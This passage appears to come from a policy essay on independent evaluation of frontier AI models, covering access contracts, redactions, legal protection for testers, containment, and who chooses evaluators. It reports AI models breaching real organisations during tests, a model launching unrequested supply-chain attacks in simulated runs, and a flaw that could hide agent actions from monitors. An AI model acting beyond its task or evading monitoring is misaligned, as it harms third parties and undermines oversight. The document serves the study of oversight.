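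The longer tests are also tightly limited. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo Research gets access only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo Research may question.

### Publication and payment

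In 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers. Under these contracts, a tester may publish research if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that the public can't use, anything the tester has produced with that version, and the terms of the contract.

Suppose our evaluator had signed these terms. Its score of 143 came from the version without safeguards, which the public will never use, so it would stay confidential after the product's launch unless the developer approved the score's release. The evaluator also couldn't explain which clause prevented it from publishing. Under another extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

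OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular published after such a review. These reports show that OpenAI does approve some publications, but outsiders can't tell how often it has refused or how much testers cut to get approval, because they don't see the drafts.

The EU code limits such vetoes only in its provisions on monitoring after release. Under Measure 3.5, a developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would increase the risk. Appendix 3.5, on outside tests before release, contains no such limit, so an evaluator has to negotiate one.

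The terms of the two OpenAI projects in 2026 differ most on redactions. After the summer test of the monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the test ended. METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently reveal what it had removed, so readers of the summary can't tell whether it leaves out a minor detail or another flaw.

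Under the November agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

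This is an improvement, because readers will at least know where the gaps are. It will still be hard to prove that OpenAI requested a redaction because a finding was embarrassing, since the same sentence may be both embarrassing and confidential. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Our evaluator could avoid part of the problem by agreeing before the test that it will publish the total score, the version tested and the access it had, whatever the result, so that the two sides would argue only about the details.

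Developers need to make a similar commitment about payment in advance. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or in credit for using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out a bonus for a reassuring report, but the evaluator still has an interest in getting the next contract. A developer could reduce that interest by agreeing to several tests at once and paying for them all in advance.

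### Legal protection for testers

Measure 3.5 of the Code includes a safe harbour for outside evaluators who examine a model after release. The developer may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. "Technically" would cover closing an evaluator's account, which costs a developer much less than a lawsuit. The protection holds as long as evaluators:

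- don't intentionally disrupt the service;
- don't intentionally access confidential user data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across;
- don't intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety;
- don't use their findings to threaten anybody;
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

The first three conditions excuse accidents, which is important when the model being tested can act by itself. However, a developer's promise not to act against the evaluator doesn't bind anyone else. If a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital can still sue or call the police. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree on who pays for harm to others, and both should try to make such harm impossible.

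### Containing the model and suspending the test

This danger became real in 2026. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of these incidents ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them.

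The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, which shows how a test can provoke the same behaviour without harming anyone. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task without being asked to. Such an attack tampers with software that the victim will install. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is about 97% for Astra (1 − 0.708^10) and 48% for Sol. A model might behave differently with real targets, but no evaluator should connect a test to the internet and rely on the model to stay within its instructions.

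The party that builds the test environment can best prevent the model from escaping, so it should be responsible for containment, and the other party should be able to inspect the environment. Before the first run, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. If the task needs a network, every machine on it should belong to the test. Both parties need a way to stop a run. They also need a deadline, in hours, for reporting an escape to each other and to the owner of any affected system.

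Anthropic's halt also shows why the right to suspend needs limits. The company had a good reason to stop, and any agreement should allow a developer to do so at once. But a developer could use the same power to end a test that was going badly. Even an honest suspension costs the evaluator its time, and if the release date stays the same, a suspended test can become a missing one. For the 400 biology questions, the two sides could agree on these terms:

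- Either side may stop the test immediately if a model reaches a system outside it, somebody steals a login, or one side breaks the security terms. A bad score is not a reason.
- Whoever stops the test gives the reason in writing within one business day.
- The suspension covers only tests that share the fault. A cyber test that escaped its sandbox is no reason to stop a multiple-choice test that needs no network.
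- Suspended days don't count towards the 20.
- If the sides can't agree to resume within ten business days, a person they chose beforehand decides.
- If the developer releases the model before the test is complete, it discloses that fact with the release, and the evaluator may publish its results so far.

The evaluator also needs a right to withdraw. Suppose the developer keeps withholding the version without safeguards and then cites "external testing" in its launch announcement. An evaluator bound to keep the contract's terms secret could leave, but it couldn't correct the impression that it had tested the model properly. It should therefore insist on the right to announce its withdrawal and list the access it asked for and did not get.

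## Who decides on access: objections and alternatives

Under structured access, the company being examined chooses its examiners, approves their tools, picks the version of the model they see and often reads their report before the public does, all without breaking any rules or lying. An evaluator that withdraws and says why can embarrass the company, but it can't make the company give anyone else access.

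Suppose eight evaluators could look for a dangerous flaw, and their methods would catch it 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% of the time. Picking one at random would give a 45% chance of finding the flaw. A developer that knows their past work can invite the one with the 10% method, who will probably find nothing and honestly report that. The developer may not intend this, and may just prefer evaluators who cause few delays. An enclave doesn't help, since it can't show whether a test was any good.

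### Shevlane's reply

Shevlane himself calls the centralisation of power an obvious criticism of structured access. He replies that developers need not keep control over access decisions. Governments could set standards for which capabilities companies offer, in what form and to whom, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to minors. They could also require developers to allow outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead. Shevlane also suggests a central hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities.

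Shevlane also responds to the proposal to solve the problem by publishing the models. Borrowing from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he distinguishes the freedom to use something from the power to control how others use it. Publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody that power. It may even make collective rules harder to set, because no community can enforce them once everyone has a copy. He also doubts that less powerful people would gain most from free access, since an employee, for example, can't use an AI surveillance system on their boss.

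This is a good argument against treating publication as democratic control, but it doesn't defend structured access as companies practise it, which gives both the freedom and the power to the developer rather than the public. Shevlane accepts that only a wider framework of governance would spread the power, so his reply depends on whether anyone other than the developer has taken over the decisions on access.

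### When the developer decides alone

Developers still made most decisions about access in 2026. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October Reuters report published by CNA, notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI has also tried to shape what reviewers look at by publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. This delay is normal in computer security, but it is unusual for the party under examination to write the rules.

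Money can also influence a review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture seems to have such business with Anthropic.

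Some nonprofits do this work without payment. Transluce takes none for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and equipment. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Both still need the companies' goodwill to be invited again. Refusing payment also limits how many evaluators there can be. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the field needs a viable business model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to reproduce a CNBC report.

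The same report describes how OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators have lost a source of information, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

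### A register or a neutral body

A public register of auditors would be a small step away from letting developers choose their auditors freely. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a register where AI auditors enrol and people can report their misconduct. A register helps people find out who an auditor is and gives auditors a reputation to lose, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the weakest auditor on it. Financial auditing has the same problem, since companies hire their own auditors, though from a regulated profession.

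A neutral body that assigned evaluators would take that choice away from the developer. If it drew two of the eight evaluators in the example at random, at least one would catch the flaw about 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the developer's preferred evaluator. The body would need funding that developers couldn't withdraw, and someone would have to monitor its conflicts of interest.

*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced on 27 March 2026 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The two will use PySyft and later tools to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards and recommendations, including on how to measure whether AI makes workers more productive.

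The agreement gives CAISI no authority to decide who examines a model, but it could weaken a common reason for refusing outside tests. Developers will find it harder to argue that a test would endanger their secrets if a government agency has shown that such tests can be run safely. A developer that doesn't want the test for other reasons can still ignore voluntary standards.

### The state

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act takes the decision away from the developer. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information the company supplied is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including access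 to source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has therefore been able, in principle, to appoint the evaluator with the 400 biology questions, and the developer couldn't reject that evaluator for being too strict. However, Article 92 doesn't mention versions without safeguards, so a developer might argue that access to the product is enough. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission has a weaker case for examining a model that only a company's own staff use. The Commission also depends on a small pool of specialists. METR, for instance, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, while also working with the companies.

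Evaluators got access inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 through agreements with the companies, not through Article 92. A legal power can still affect such agreements, because a developer has more reason to offer good terms if it knows the Commission could insist on access.

In the United States, AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to independent outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Even when an audit is required, its quality depends on who picks the auditor, whether the auditor can test a model without safeguards, and who gets to read the result.

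A state can also sue, and a court can then order the company to hand over documents it would not give an evaluator, though usually only after something has gone wrong. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in the same week in November that the company named its assessors. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

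### How Europe handles platform data

The EU already has a scheme in which a regulator, not the company or the evaluator, has the final say on access. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers who want to study the systemic risks of very large online platforms apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data.

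The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

For the 400 questions, a similar rule would let the developer object that raw activations reveal its architecture, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as a probe that runs on its own server. It couldn't refuse access on the grounds that it expected a bad score. Someone with no stake in the result would still hear the developer's case for protecting its secrets.

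However, the scheme covers only data, not experiments on a running model, which need computing power and engineers. Its conditions also exclude many capable people, such as researchers with no institutional affiliation. Enforcement can also be slow, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced before a case ends. In December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings, the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under a related provision.

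| Who decides | Who picks the evaluator | On what grounds the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Any |
| The developer, with a public register | The developer, from the register | Any, for a particular evaluator |
| A neutral body that assigns evaluators (a proposal) | The body | Those in the body's rules |
| The Commission, under Article 92 | The Commission | None without risking a fine, though it can challenge the decision in court |
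| A national regulator, under the rules for platform data | Researchers apply and the regulator vets them | Missing data, security and confidentiality |

### Publishing the weights instead

If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to ask permission to study it. An evaluator can use any method, repeat other people's experiments and keep its queries on its own computers. Much of the evidence on what deeper access adds exists only because researchers could train models with public weights and examine their internals.

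However, open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. According to the forum post that ranked the causes of the model access gap, public models were expected to trail the best internal ones by another three to six months. Adding the two would put open models roughly six to nine months behind what leading companies use internally, though the two estimates measure different things. Open models therefore can't replace a test of the newest closed one. A flaw that one company's training introduced may also be absent from another company's model.

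Downloadable models are useful as a baseline. Suppose one answers 130 of the 400 biology questions correctly and the unreleased model answers 143. The difference is about what chance would produce, so the unreleased model gives a criminal little that the downloadable one doesn't. If the downloadable model had scored 101, no better than guessing, the unreleased model's 143 would be much more worrying.

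A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control of them. If someone fine-tunes the model to bring back dangerous knowledge, as Che and colleagues did, the developer can't withdraw the weights. Publication therefore suits models whose worst use the developer and others would accept. A model that may help someone make a weapon has to be tested before the developer decides whether to publish it, and until then outsiders need some form of controlled access.

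### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company are an alternative to an interface, and they can examine far more than the model. Apollo Research, which wants evaluators to see models long before release, also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. An interface to a finished model reveals little about those procedures.

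In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies have since carried out these pledges to different extents.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

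Anthropic is giving other evaluators less access than METR has. It plans three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It would therefore need Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

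METR's first major results from Anthropic appeared on 5 November and came from a separate project that began before the pledge. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration.

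In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had chosen METR and had the right to redact its report, yet METR published this disagreement just before the company's planned stock market launch. This is the best evidence so far that reviewers chosen by the developer don't always reach favorable conclusions.

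According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons may be true, but only Anthropic decided how much weight to give each.

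OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI itself described the project as less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

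Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which the public can't examine in any other way. In return, it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The committee is more independent than management but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

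Critics think these terms break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to an NPR report reproduced by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall short of the promise but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

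A small team may be unable to use all the access it is given. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the same arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell also prefers six people to none, but he objects to treating what they had time to read as a verdict on the whole company.

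Embedding evaluators also gives up some of the protection an interface can provide. An evaluator working on the developer's devices can't easily hide its questions from the developer, and its staff learn secrets that output limits can't protect once they are known. An enclave would be better for the 400 questions, but someone has to be on site to find out whether the developer's monitoring would detect a model misbehaving.

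### False assurance

Krell's worry applies more strongly to technical methods, because a signature or a mathematical proof looks more conclusive than a consultant's opinion. A developer could cryptographically commit to its model, run an approved test in an enclave and publish a genuine result that covers only a small part of the danger.

The damage depends on how far readers overrate the test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and the audit would catch it 30% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

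(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.15,

or 15%. A reader who believes that the audit catches 90% of such flaws will put it at about 2%. If that reader is a regulator or a hospital deciding whether to use the model, the audit may have done more harm than having none.

Evaluators make this worse when they keep a test simple so that the developer will approve it, since a count of right answers is easier to approve than an open-ended investigation. But the same problem affects every kind of audit, and proof that a narrow test ran correctly is better than a claim that nobody can check. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing the test's scope beside the result, as Transluce's and Apollo Research's agreements allow.

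### Disclosing less, and shutting people out

Privacy technology can also become an excuse for publishing less. A company that might once have published a summary of its training data can instead let approved researchers query the data and call this transparency. The public then learns only what those researchers choose to ask and are allowed to report. Anthropic explains its use of evaluators in similar terms, saying that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the material and share their conclusions.

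Controlled access is reasonable for information that would help an attacker or a rival, where the alternative is usually secrecy. It is a poor reason for withholding something that a company could safely publish. A regulator could set what every developer has to publish and treat controlled access as an addition. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency.

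Use controls have a different drawback, which is that they also block people who want to use a model for good reasons. Suppose 100 of a service's million users want help with a weapon. A filter that stops 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block 9,999 legitimate users, so more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Many will be students, doctors and biologists, because their questions look the most alarming. An evaluator without a famous institution behind it may also be wrongly refused when it applies for access.

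Shevlane answers that a developer can vet users and give them different tiers of access. He adds that the same controls can protect people, for instance by denying a model to a government that wants it for political repression. But vetting tends to favour people who already have credentials. A developer also gains little from admitting one more unknown researcher and may be blamed if that person turns out to be dangerous, so it will tend to refuse too often. Publishing the criteria and giving reasons for each refusal would help, but rejected applicants also need a way to appeal to someone outside the company.
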